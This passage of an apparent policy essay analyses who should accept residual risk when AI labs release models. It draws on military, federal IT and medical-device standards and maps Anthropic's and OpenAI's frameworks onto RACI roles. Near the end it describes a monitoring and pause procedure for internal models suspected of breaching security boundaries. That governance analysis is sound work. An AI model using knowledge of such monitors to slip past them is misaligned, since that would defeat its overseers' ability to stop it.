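*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) comes closest to disputing the rule. Rubio-Licht argues that evaluators need leverage, and that a company whose model fails a safety evaluation should have to fix it or not release it. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants mandatory correction of faults and a "clear allocation of responsibilities". Anthropic's policy also describes an ideal for the whole industry in which third parties determine whether developers'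 safety arguments are adequate.

These proposals would take some discretion away from executives, and there is a strong case for that when the danger is severe and the test is reliable. They do not require evaluators to be accountable for the launch. Even if a failed test automatically blocks a release, the evaluators only supply the result. The people who set the pass mark made the decision in advance, so they should answer for it.

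## Assigning the acceptance of residual risk

Once a company has sound test results, it knows roughly how dangerous its model still is, and someone has to decide whether to release it despite that risk. AI companies have only a few years' experience of accepting residual risk, while the US armed forces, federal IT departments and medical device makers have decades, so their written rules are a good starting point for choosing who should accept it.

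### Stating the risk so that someone can accept it

The person who signs to accept a residual risk needs to know what could happen, how bad it would be, how likely it is with the safeguards running, how far the estimate could be wrong, and who would suffer. "Some cyber risk" is too vague for anyone to accept meaningfully. The statement below covers these points, with invented figures, for a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

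| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | An attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems |
| Severity | Deaths from delayed treatment, and about $200 million in losses |
| Likelihood after safeguards | 1 in 500 during the first year of public access (1 in 20 without safeguards) |
| Uncertainty | Anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, mainly because nobody knows how many capable attackers will try |
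| Who bears it | Patients and the hospital; the company only if a court makes it pay |

The likelihood needs a unit of exposure. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E, counts accidents against a stated number of units, such as flight hours or missile firings. For a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day, a likelihood of one in a million per conversation means ten incidents a day.

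The phrase "after safeguards" also needs care, because some safeguards are much weaker than others. MIL-STD-882E ranks them, from designing out the hazard at the top to signs, procedures and training at the bottom. For its two most severe categories of harm, engineers should avoid relying on the bottom group alone. A usage policy that forbids hacking belongs in that group because it restrains only people who obey it. The statement therefore shouldn't assume that such a policy reduces the risk by much.

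In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI also considers the scale and probability of harm, adds safety margins, and treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The severe harms it describes include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas MIL-STD-882E classes one death as "catastrophic". A company also needs somebody to accept the risk of incidents between these two thresholds, such as one that kills 20 people.

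### Why equal expected losses can need different signatures

The usual way to compare risks is by expected loss:

expected loss = probability × severity

In the hospital example, a 1 in 500 chance of losing $200 million gives an expected loss of $400,000, with an uncertainty range of $40,000 to $4 million. The deaths need to be listed separately unless the company is willing to assign them a dollar value.

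The formula is useful for ranking similar risks, but it hides differences that matter for choosing the signatory. Take two risks:

- a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing $10 billion: 0.000001 × $10,000,000,000 = $10,000

A large company can pay $1 million and carry on. It also soon gets some evidence about whether its estimate of 1 in 100 was right, because over 100 launches with this risk, it has about a 63% chance of suffering the loss at least once.

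A $10 billion loss would bankrupt most companies and leave many victims without compensation. Past launches also provide almost no evidence of whether the estimate is right. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher, the company would still have about a 90% chance of completing 100 launches without an accident to reveal the error. The expected loss per launch would then be $10 million instead of $10,000.

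A department head with a budget of several million dollars could reasonably accept the million-dollar risk. Accepting the ten-billion-dollar risk requires someone who can commit the whole company, and arguably also someone outside it.

### Higher ranks for graver risks

MIL-STD-882E rates each risk by severity and probability, and a table converts the two ratings into one of four risk levels. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets who may accept risks at each level. The examples below use the sample probabilities in the appendix to MIL-STD-882E.

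| Level | Example | Who accepts | Users' representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Death or a loss of at least $10 million, at 1 in 1,000 or more | The top acquisition executive of the service or the department | Must agree first |
| Serious | The same harm, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | An official at the level of program executive officer | Must agree first |
| Medium | The same harm, below 1 in a million | The program manager | Takes part |
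| Low | A loss under $100,000, below 1 in 100 | The program manager | Takes part |

The principle is sound, but the table handles the two $10,000 risks badly. It rates a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million as High, so the decision goes to the acquisition executive. It rates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing $10 billion as only Serious, so a lower-ranking official can accept it. If the estimated probability fell slightly below 1 in 1,000,000, the program manager could accept the risk alone.

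This happens because the top severity category covers all losses of $10 million or more. The department can approve adapted tables, and an AI company that copies the method should add categories for much larger harms. The company's highest authority could decide whether to accept any risk of a loss greater than the company's worth, however low the estimated probability, because that estimate is the least reliable part of the risk statement.

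Requiring more senior people to accept higher risks gives others a reason to rate a risk just low enough to keep the decision for themselves. The person who would accept the risk should therefore not rate it. The head of evaluation, who already answers for the adequacy of the tests, is a better choice.

For equipment going into service, the users' representative is a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use it. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed. The representative must be at the same level as the person accepting the risk, so that someone who wants the equipment cannot simply rely on higher rank to overrule those who have to use it. According to a US Air Force briefing published by the NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, this lets operators and maintainers block the acceptance of a risk they find unacceptable.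 They therefore have a veto, whereas a C in a RACI matrix would only entitle them to be consulted.

Some local rules are looser. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, the commander approves High risks and need not coordinate with anyone outside the centre first. Under the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), the centre's supplement to the safety rules, two safety offices elsewhere in the Air Force learn of the acceptance within five working days, so their RACI role is Informed (I). People may already have faced the danger by then, though the offices can still object to the next decision.

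MIL-STD-882E also has a useful rule for missing tests. Because engineers cannot estimate the failure rate of a software function from historical data, the standard prescribes analyses and tests according to how much harm the software could do and how much control it has. If a program skips any of this work for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment and ask the acquisition executive to accept the High risk.

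AI companies could adopt this rule almost unchanged. A product manager who wanted to skip a two-week test of a model's hacking ability would have to ask the chief executive to accept the worst plausible result, and getting that acceptance would often be harder than running the test.

Under the standard, officials also accept risk more than once. An earlier version had a term for the risk left after all measures were in place, but MIL-STD-882E dropped it, according to another NDIA briefing, from 2012. Officials now accept the risk before each event that exposes people to a known hazard, including tests, and again if later evidence changes the estimate. For an AI model, that would mean accepting the risk before staff start using it and again before the public does.

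### The authorizing official in federal agencies

For each computer system in a US federal agency, one senior manager decides whether to accept the remaining risk. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2018, calls this manager the authorizing official. No system may start operating without the official's approval.

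The steps before approval follow a fixed order. The system's owner assembles a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a list of faults still to be fixed. The authorizing official, or a designated representative, studies the package and determines the risk. If they decide to reduce it, assessors retest the repaired parts and add the new findings to the report without changing the original ones. The official consults the agency's senior risk manager, weighs the remaining risk against what the agency needs the system for, and approves or refuses.

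NIST (2021) lets the representative take over every duty except approving the package and accepting the risk. In a RACI matrix, this means a deputy can take on the R for analysing the risk but not the A. A chief executive could have her staff question the evaluators and draft conditions for a release, but she would have to sign the release herself. Microsoft's framework is more permissive because it lets executive officers' delegates approve a deployment.

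The ban on delegation guarantees that one identifiable person signs, but an official responsible for dozens of systems may well sign whatever the deputy prepared without reading the file. Asking the signatory to write the reasons for acceptance in her own words would help a little.

NIST also bars a system's owner from being its authorizing official, because of the conflict of interest. The military, by contrast, lets program managers accept the Medium and Low risks of their own programs. AI companies that release small updates every week will probably find the military rule more practical for minor risks, but NIST's reasoning becomes compelling as the possible harm grows.

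The authorizing official must also either oversee the system's budget or take responsibility for the work the system supports, according to *CA-6 Authorization*, the security control that sets out the role.

### Medical devices and the weighing of benefit

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, is more specific about the reasons for accepting a risk than about the rank of the person who accepts it. The manufacturer's top management sets the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the plan for each device contains criteria based on that policy. After adding safeguards, the manufacturer compares each remaining risk with these criteria.

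If a risk fails the comparison and reducing it further is impracticable, the manufacturer may examine whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. An implanted defibrillator, for instance, can give a patient a painful and unnecessary shock, but it can also restart a normal heartbeat during a cardiac arrest. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the risk remains unacceptable, and the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device.

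The manufacturer then judges all the remaining risks together, so a team can't get an unacceptable risk accepted by dividing it into small ones. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies' frameworks, by contrast, rarely specify how separate risks add up. If the total is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain. People with the appropriate authority review the whole process before the device goes on sale.

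"Benefit" in ISO 14971 means an improvement in health or patient care, so the manufacturer's profit doesn't count. An AI company could likewise exclude its own commercial gains. Its statement of benefits might include bugs that defenders will find or hours that doctors will save, but not revenue or a lead over a competitor. These may be good reasons to launch a model, but they belong in the launch decision, where everyone can recognise them as business reasons.

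The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the patient with the defibrillator gets the benefit as well as the risk and has usually agreed to the implant after talking to a doctor. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients inside may never have used the model or heard of the company. Adding up benefits and harms across different people can show that a release does more good than harm, but it gives those patients no reason to agree to it.

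### Four rules for choosing the acceptor

These three fields suggest four rules for an AI company. The person who accepts a residual risk should:

- **control the resources that could reduce it.** Otherwise she can only take the risk as it stands or turn it down, although another month of engineering might remove most of it.
- **be able to refuse the launch.** A signature from someone who cannot say no is only an acknowledgement.
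- **rank in proportion to the severity.** A larger possible harm calls for someone who can commit more of the company and who will attract more scrutiny if things go wrong.
- **not have produced the evidence.** Someone who designed the tests or built the safeguards is poorly placed to notice their faults.

The usual candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Controls the resources | Can refuse the launch | Rank | Did not produce the evidence |
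|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | No | No | Too low | Fails |
| ML engineer | No | No | Too low | Fails |
| Product manager | For one product | Usually | Enough for minor risks | Mostly passes |
| Head of safety | Only the safety budget | Only if the company grants it | Enough for many risks | Fails if the evaluators report to her |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Enough for almost all risks | Passes |
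| Board | Yes, through the executives | Yes | The highest in the company | Passes |

Evaluators and ML engineers clearly should not be the ones who accept the residual risk. They know the model best, which is a reason to consult them about the statement of risk. An engineer who thinks the stated likelihood is too low should be able to put that on record.

The product manager can reasonably accept small, reversible risks, such as a chatbot that sometimes gives a customer the wrong opening hours. If every such risk went to an executive for acceptance, she would soon stop reading the requests. For anything worse, the product manager's interest in the launch is too strong, and NIST would exclude him because he owns the system.

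The head of safety is the hardest candidate to assess. She understands the danger better than any other senior manager, and she usually has less to gain from a launch than the product managers do. Many people would trust her signature more than the chief executive's. But she often manages the people who produced the evidence, and she rarely controls the engineers, computing power or launch dates that could reduce the risk. If she alone accepts the risk, the chief executive can also say after an accident that the safety department approved the model.

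She is more useful as someone whose agreement the company needs. MIL-STD-882E gives this kind of veto to a representative of the users, who holds the same rank as the person accepting the risk. A company could give her one through the safeguards row of the matrix, provided her own team did not build those safeguards.

The chief executive passes all four tests but is still an awkward choice, because none of the tests covers who gains from a release. Nobody has a greater interest in a successful launch, except perhaps the largest shareholders. NIST's separation of owner and acceptor fails at this level because the chief executive in some sense owns every system in the company. Choosing someone more junior would not solve this, because the chief executive could pressure that person and would be accountable for less.

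A board can overrule the chief executive, and any independent directors on it have less to gain. But it meets infrequently and relies on summaries that the executives prepare. It also acts as a group, which brings back the problem of several As in one row, even if the chart shows a single A for the board.

The chief executive should personally accept the gravest risks, so that one named person with control over resources is accountable. A board committee should also have to consent, and the matrix should list its consent in a separate row. The committee should hear directly from the evaluators so that it doesn't depend on the chief executive's summary. Senior executives outside the product team can accept intermediate risks. A company with 12 employees won't have enough people for this, and the founder will probably sign everything, so it has a greater need for an outsider who can object.

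### Whether a company can accept a risk for the public

All six candidates work for the company or sit on its board, while many of the people who could be harmed have no connection with it. Critics can fairly object that "acceptance" is therefore the wrong word. A company can accept the risk of losing its own money, but if it releases a model that might help someone start an epidemic, it imposes a risk on strangers, even if someone at the company has signed for it.

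The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose a company worth $2 billion takes a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion loss. It cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $2,000, while the expected loss to everyone is $10,000. An honest executive who looked only at the company's accounts would understate the risk by a factor of five, and the error grows with the size of the loss.

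In US federal practice, authorizing officials accept risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to their own agency. *CA-6 Authorization* requires these officials to be federal employees, so a contractor may build the system but cannot accept the risk on the public's behalf.

Those who defend letting the company accept the residual risk reply that every industry exposes strangers to some danger. Car makers don't ask each pedestrian for permission, and they couldn't sell cars if they had to. Holding a model back can also harm others who had no say, such as hospitals that would have used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. And the company often has the best information about the model and is the only party able to stop the release in time, so defenders think it should not be excused from deciding.

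These arguments show that somebody inside the company has to make the decision and answer for it, but not that the company's approval is enough. Pedestrians don't agree to the risk from each new car model, but legislators set safety rules, courts award damages, and insurers pay many of those damages. The case for letting a company decide depends heavily on arrangements like these, and some of them are much weaker for AI.

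| Arrangement | What it adds | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Consent from a regulator | A decision by people who answer to the public | Needs expert staff and time, and stops at the border |
| Outside review | A check on whether the stated risk is right | Reviewers have no mandate to consent for anyone |
| Insurance | Money for victims, and a price on the risk | Policies have limits, and insurers lack data on disasters that have never happened |
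| Disclosure | A chance for users to stay away and for others to object | Does little for people who never use the model, and some details would help attackers |

A regulator's consent comes closest to consent from the public. It can work alongside a company's own acceptance, as it does with medical devices. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices have to judge the residual risk themselves and then convince an outside authority before they can sell the product. A regulator can make mistakes or come under pressure from the industry, but voters and courts have some power to correct it, and they have no comparable power over a private risk committee.

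Insurance is useful for medium-sized harms. An insurer that would have to pay for hospital break-ins has a financial reason to examine the safeguards, and a high premium makes part of the public's risk a cost to the company before anything goes wrong. The company would probably find no insurer willing to cover the full ten-billion-dollar loss, and that refusal would be worth reporting to the board.

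Outside review and disclosure help others judge the company's claims, but neither amounts to permission to release the model. A company can publish an excellent report on a risk that most readers find intolerable and still release the model.

A company that has no regulator to ask could partly follow the example of the users' representative in MIL-STD-882E. The company could appoint someone to represent the people exposed, such as a hospital security specialist for the intrusion risk, and require that person's agreement before accepting a grave risk. The military version is limited because its representative is a command or agency, not a civilian who lives beside the test range. A representative whom the company picks and pays would also need the same protections as an independent evaluator.

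A company can therefore be accountable for a risk to the public, but it cannot consent to that risk on the public's behalf. This distinction matters little in practice for harms the company could fully repair or pay for. For harms beyond its means, the company should seek agreement from an outside body with a public mandate. If no such body exists, the company should state openly in its acceptance that it is imposing the risk, and on whom.

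### What a valid acceptance contains

An acceptance needs limits, or people will apply it to things the signatory never considered. It should state what it covers, its conditions, when it expires, and who gave it. After a decision to begin with a staged release, the acceptance of the hospital risk might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.1 with its current filters, for 200 vetted security firms; no public access |
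| Conditions | Full logging, daily review of alerts, and an engineer on call who can cut off access |
| Expiry | 31 March, or earlier if anyone defeats the filters or the model gains new tools |
| Named person | The chief executive, by name, with the date and her reasons |

The scope has to identify the safeguards as well as the model, because a version with a weaker filter carries a different risk. MIL-STD-882E requires the government to keep a record of the exact configuration behind each acceptance for the life of the system. The likelihood in the example also needs a new estimate, because the figure of 1 in 500 was for a year of public access.

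The acceptor can attach conditions rather than accept or reject the risk outright. Under the NIST framework, an authorizing official can limit the number of users, the hours of use or the available functions, or require closer monitoring. The official then checks whether the owner meets these conditions. An AI company should decide in advance what happens if someone breaks a condition, and the simplest rule is that the acceptance lapses.

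An expiry date makes someone look at the risk again even if nothing has obviously gone wrong. Under NIST's guidance, the official who accepts the risk sets the date and can bring it forward if concerns grow. Agencies may drop the fixed date for a system if their monitoring is good enough to support continuous decisions about the risk, but they must still set how often the official reviews that risk. Few AI companies could show that their monitoring would reveal most serious misuse, although companies may be tempted to use this exception widely.

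Events can make a risk acceptance obsolete before it expires. OpenAI's framework handles this well on paper because it requires the company to record why a risk is acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. However, its section on responsibility names two legal entities but no individual who accepts the risk, and it refers to a separate document for the details of deployment governance.

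The person named in the acceptance should have held the post and had the authority to accept the risk on the day of signing. If she leaves, her successor should review the acceptance and either sign it again or withdraw it. Smith and Erwin advise listing roles instead of names, which suits the matrix because it should stay valid when staff change. The acceptance records one person's judgement at one time, so it should include the name as well as the role.

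Conditions and expiry dates lose most of their effect if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The company can stop distributing the files, but it cannot recall copies or keep filters running on other people's computers. The acceptor should therefore assume that the safeguards can be removed and that the decision is permanent. The matrix should assign this decision to someone more senior than it would for an otherwise similar release through an online service.

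## Who holds the final decision at AI companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision about a model's risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes it alone or appoints someone else to do so. Neither company's policy normally requires the board to agree first, even for the most serious risks.

The two policies describe duties in ordinary prose, which has to be translated into RACI roles. People who test or draft get an R, and anyone who "approves" or "determines" gets an A. Some sentences leave the A blank because they don't identify who decides. For example, OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved".

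### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic makes its main judgement in a Risk Report. The report covers every model the company offers to the public, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. In it, Anthropic analyses the risk that remains from each danger after safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

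The letters below follow from version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Task | Letter and holder | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and write the report | R: in-house experts | "conduct risk assessments and draft the Risk Report" |
| Criticise the draft | C: other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" |
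| Judge the assessment and settle the plans for deployment | A: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "make the ultimate determination" |
| Learn of the decision | I: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | "promptly share their decision(s)" |
| Approve a report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers | A: board and trust | "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" |
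| Change the policy | R: chief executive and officer; A: board; C: trust | "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" |

The board and the trust receive the staff's criticisms along with the report and the decision. This is a useful protection, because an expert's concern that the danger has been understated can reach the directors even if the chief executive disagrees. But the directors read the criticism after the decision, and the policy doesn't give the expert a right to speak to them in person.

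Anthropic also informs many employees. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 of them, and a version with minimal redactions with all staff who hold regular clearance. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the unredacted report. The company narrowed the rule because some information relevant to the risk was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing workforce.

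### Two names in the accountable cell

The third row has two As, which breaks Smith and Erwin's rule of exactly one per row. Presumably both people must agree, so either can block a release. Anthropic does not state in the policy what happens if they disagree.

For a new launch, the lack of a tie-breaker does little harm, because the model stays unreleased if either of the two refuses, which is the cautious result. But if the officer wants to withdraw a model already in use and the chief executive doesn't, customers go on using it because there is no joint decision to withdraw it. A company with two As should therefore add a rule that the more cautious of the two prevails until someone above them settles the dispute.

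The joint A usefully gives a veto to someone whose job is to apply the safety policy, and standard RACI has no letter for a veto. But it also creates the problem Gilmore and Nelson warned about. After an accident, the chief executive can say he relied on the officer's judgement of the risk, and the officer can say the launch was a business decision.

Splitting the row in two would keep the veto and remove most of the excuse. The officer would first approve the risk assessment, and the chief executive would then accept the risk and decide on the launch. Anthropic's sentence already lists the assessment and the deployment plans separately, so the change would take little redrafting.

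The strength of the officer's veto depends on the officer's position in the company, which the policy says little about. It describes the officer as a "designated member of staff" without specifying who appoints the officer, who can remove them or whom they report to. The post is evidently senior, since the policy guarantees staff a way to report breaches to an executive who doesn't work under the officer.

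The officer also has a lot of duties for one person, including proposing changes to the policy, overseeing how the company carries it out, approving decisions under it and making "judgment calls on policy interpretation". An officer who finds a rule inconvenient can interpret it loosely without the board's approval, then propose a new rule, which the board does have to approve.

### Launches between Anthropic's reports

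Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. If a report comes out in February and the company wants to launch a new model in April, the policy can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the chief executive and the officer already decided on the April launch in February, because their determination covers "any downstream deployment or development plans". On the other, the launch needs its own decision. The officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", but Anthropic does not define "relevant", and the clause doesn't mention the chief executive. The second reading gives the chart a single A, but it would leave the officer as the only named approver of a launch that nobody had assessed in February.

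Anthropic's policy requires a separate published analysis when the company publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, the company has 30 days to publish the analysis from the day it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Staff could be using the model throughout those 30 days. The policy does not specify who writes or approves these analyses, so both the R and the A are blank.

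Anthropic requires each of its Risk Reports to discuss how the company decided to deploy the most worrying internal models since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned. This resembles how banks compare a model's forecasts with what actually happened. The review would work better if each report named who made each decision, because a review of what the company decided gives no individual a reason to be more careful next time.

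### When the case rests on competitors

A company can defend a release by arguing that the model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. Suppose that existing models create a 1% chance per year of a disastrous cyberattack and that a new model would raise it to 1.1%. A 1.1% chance may be intolerable, but the new model accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of it.

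But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After ten releases, the chance is 2% per year, and every company involved can truthfully say that it added only a tenth of a percentage point. An executive under pressure to keep up with rivals also has a strong incentive to accept the argument.

Anthropic therefore requires both the board and the trust to approve the report if a marginal analysis "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so at least one body with a veto has little to gain from keeping up with competitors. This rule comes close to the separate RACI row for board consent that suits the gravest risks, but it depends on the kind of argument the company makes, not on the severity of the harm. A model that could help cause a catastrophe would not go to the board for approval if the executives were satisfied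 with its safeguards and didn't rely on a marginal analysis.

The policy also does not specify who determines whether the comparison plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation, and may therefore end up deciding whether their own decision needs higher approval.

The same policy has a better rule for redactions. A public Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it is. If Anthropic used the same rule for marginal analyses, the trust could review a case without waiting for the executives to send it.

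### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of ability. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing dangers and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

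The process starts with automated tests, whose results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

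| Task | Letter and holder | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Write up the test results | R: open | "are compiled into a Capabilities Report" |
| Settle whether the framework covers a doubtful case | A: Safety Advisory Group | "responsible for making the final determination" |
| Assess the remaining risk and recommend a course | R: Safety Advisory Group | "providing recommendations on potential next steps" |
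| Accept the risk and decide on launch | A: chief executive or designee | "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions" |
| Oversee the process | I, with a right to ask for more: Safety and Security Committee | "given visibility into processes" |
| Overturn a decision | A: board | "may reverse a decision" |
| Change the framework | R: Safety Advisory Group; A: leadership | "processed according to the standard decision-making process" |

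The fourth row has a single A, which Anthropic's chart lacks, and OpenAI states clearly what it covers. But the row combines accepting the risk with approving the launch, so someone reading the records might not be able to tell whether a leader misjudged the danger or knowingly accepted it for the sake of the product.

### An adviser that leadership need not wait for

The Safety Advisory Group does most of the analysis, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without its participation. The framework states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Its role is weaker than an ordinary C (Consulted), because the leaders do not have to wait for the advice that the group must give on every release the framework covers.

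The rule makes sense in an emergency. If a released model were helping attackers, the chief executive should be able to cut off access without waiting for a committee. A fast track already exists for such cases, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. But the rule also applies to launches, which are rarely as urgent. OpenAI could keep the benefit by letting leaders stop a model without the group's advice but requiring that advice before a release.

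The group also depends on the people it advises. Leadership appoints the chair and the members and decides whether to reappoint them. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who argued against an important launch in November might be up for renewal in January. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so a majority of members cannot overrule a chair who favours release. OpenAI rotates the membership to bring in fresh perspectives, which is a fair aim, but longer terms that only the board could end would serve it almost as well.

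Another weakness is that OpenAI sets no minimum rank for the designee who accepts the risk in the chief executive's place, so the designee could be the head of the product. Microsoft's framework has a similar gap, whereas NIST does not let an authorizing official delegate the acceptance of risk. Either company could follow NIST's rule for its most dangerous models without requiring the chief executive to sign every minor update.

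### What OpenAI's board can reverse

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. People often describe the committee as able to overrule management, but under the framework, a committee that found a release unacceptable would have to persuade the other directors.

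The power also applies only "where necessary", and the framework doesn't require management to tell the committee before a launch. A reversal can still help a lot with a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers, because the company can switch it off, but it would come too late for a model whose weights the company had already published.

OpenAI's board has no special role when the company lowers its safety requirements in response to a competitor. OpenAI may do this if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the facts and that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The leadership that wants to release the model can decide whether these conditions are met.

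Anthropic's rule is stronger on who must approve, while OpenAI's is stronger on what the company must do. The public acknowledgement is particularly useful because it lets rivals and researchers dispute the claim that a competitor went first. A company could easily require both the acknowledgement and its board's consent.

### The end of the Preparedness team, and OpenAI's denial

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added a company spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

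The two accounts agree that senior staff lead the work on separate subjects. The Financial Times reported that these people sit within existing teams, and OpenAI doesn't dispute this. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

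On a RACI chart, the change affects the R for producing the evidence but not the A for accepting the risk. Constantin's article raises the concern that no single team now sees the whole picture. Jain may well put the parts together, and so may the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the remaining risk in every category. OpenAI had earlier put "all governance" under that group when it restructured its safety organisation, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A company that divides the work this way should still give one person the R for adding up the risks.

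The reorganisation also left the status of the Head of Preparedness unclear. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists that post among those whose holders may propose changes to the framework, but OpenAI's statement in August did not mention it.

### Which OpenAI rules apply now

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Axios described this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023. OpenAI attributed the change to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

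The old framework stayed in force in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra* (2026) to judge that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) made the same judgments under that framework at the launch two days later. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants before large training runs.

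Appendix B of the 2025 version, which contains the decision rules in the table above, therefore still appears to be the best guide to who decides. The newer Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to that appendix for details. When OpenAI published the newer document, it called the older one "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It was to halt further development of any model that did reach it until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Astra reached that threshold before the update. The old framework's appendix on safeguards gives examples only for High, so OpenAI had to work out what Critical required while it was preparing Astra for release.

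The company took the problem seriously enough to pause some training for two weeks, resume smaller work under stricter controls and delay parts of the release. But its announcements use "we" for all these decisions, including the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee must have accepted the remaining risk. The announcements don't identify which of them did, or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

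### Who can pause a model inside the company

Launch rules do not settle who can interrupt a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, but OpenAI described a procedure for this in August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

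The best feature is the default that uncertainty is enough to stop the model, so a tired engineer on a night shift doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. The assignment of roles is less clear. Three teams are responsible (R) but nobody is accountable (A), so each team could reasonably assume that another is about to act. The company could fix this by naming one person on each shift who must pause the activity if the others haven't.

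The decision to restart a paused run also needs an owner, because an engineer who can pause a run has little power if the manager of the delayed project can restart it an hour later. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It explained why the run could resume, but not who had approved it.

These controls require substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Its leadership controls that budget and also accepts the residual risk, which is the right combination. At Anthropic, the scaling officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Overseeing a budget gives less power than controlling it, which is another reason for Anthropic's chief executive to hold the A for risk acceptance.

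Anthropic's policy has no comparable procedure for pausing an internal model. The company says it may pause development or deployment whenever it sees fit, and the officer approves relevant decisions about development, but neither provision specifies what an engineer should do when an alarm goes off.

### How much discretion leaders should have

Both companies leave a great deal to their leaders' judgement. One good argument for doing so is that fixed rules about AI go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found several breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra time had produced better tests. Another rule required tests to leave a safety margin that no existing method could measure with confidence. Anthropic extended the interval to six months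 and dropped the fixed margin.

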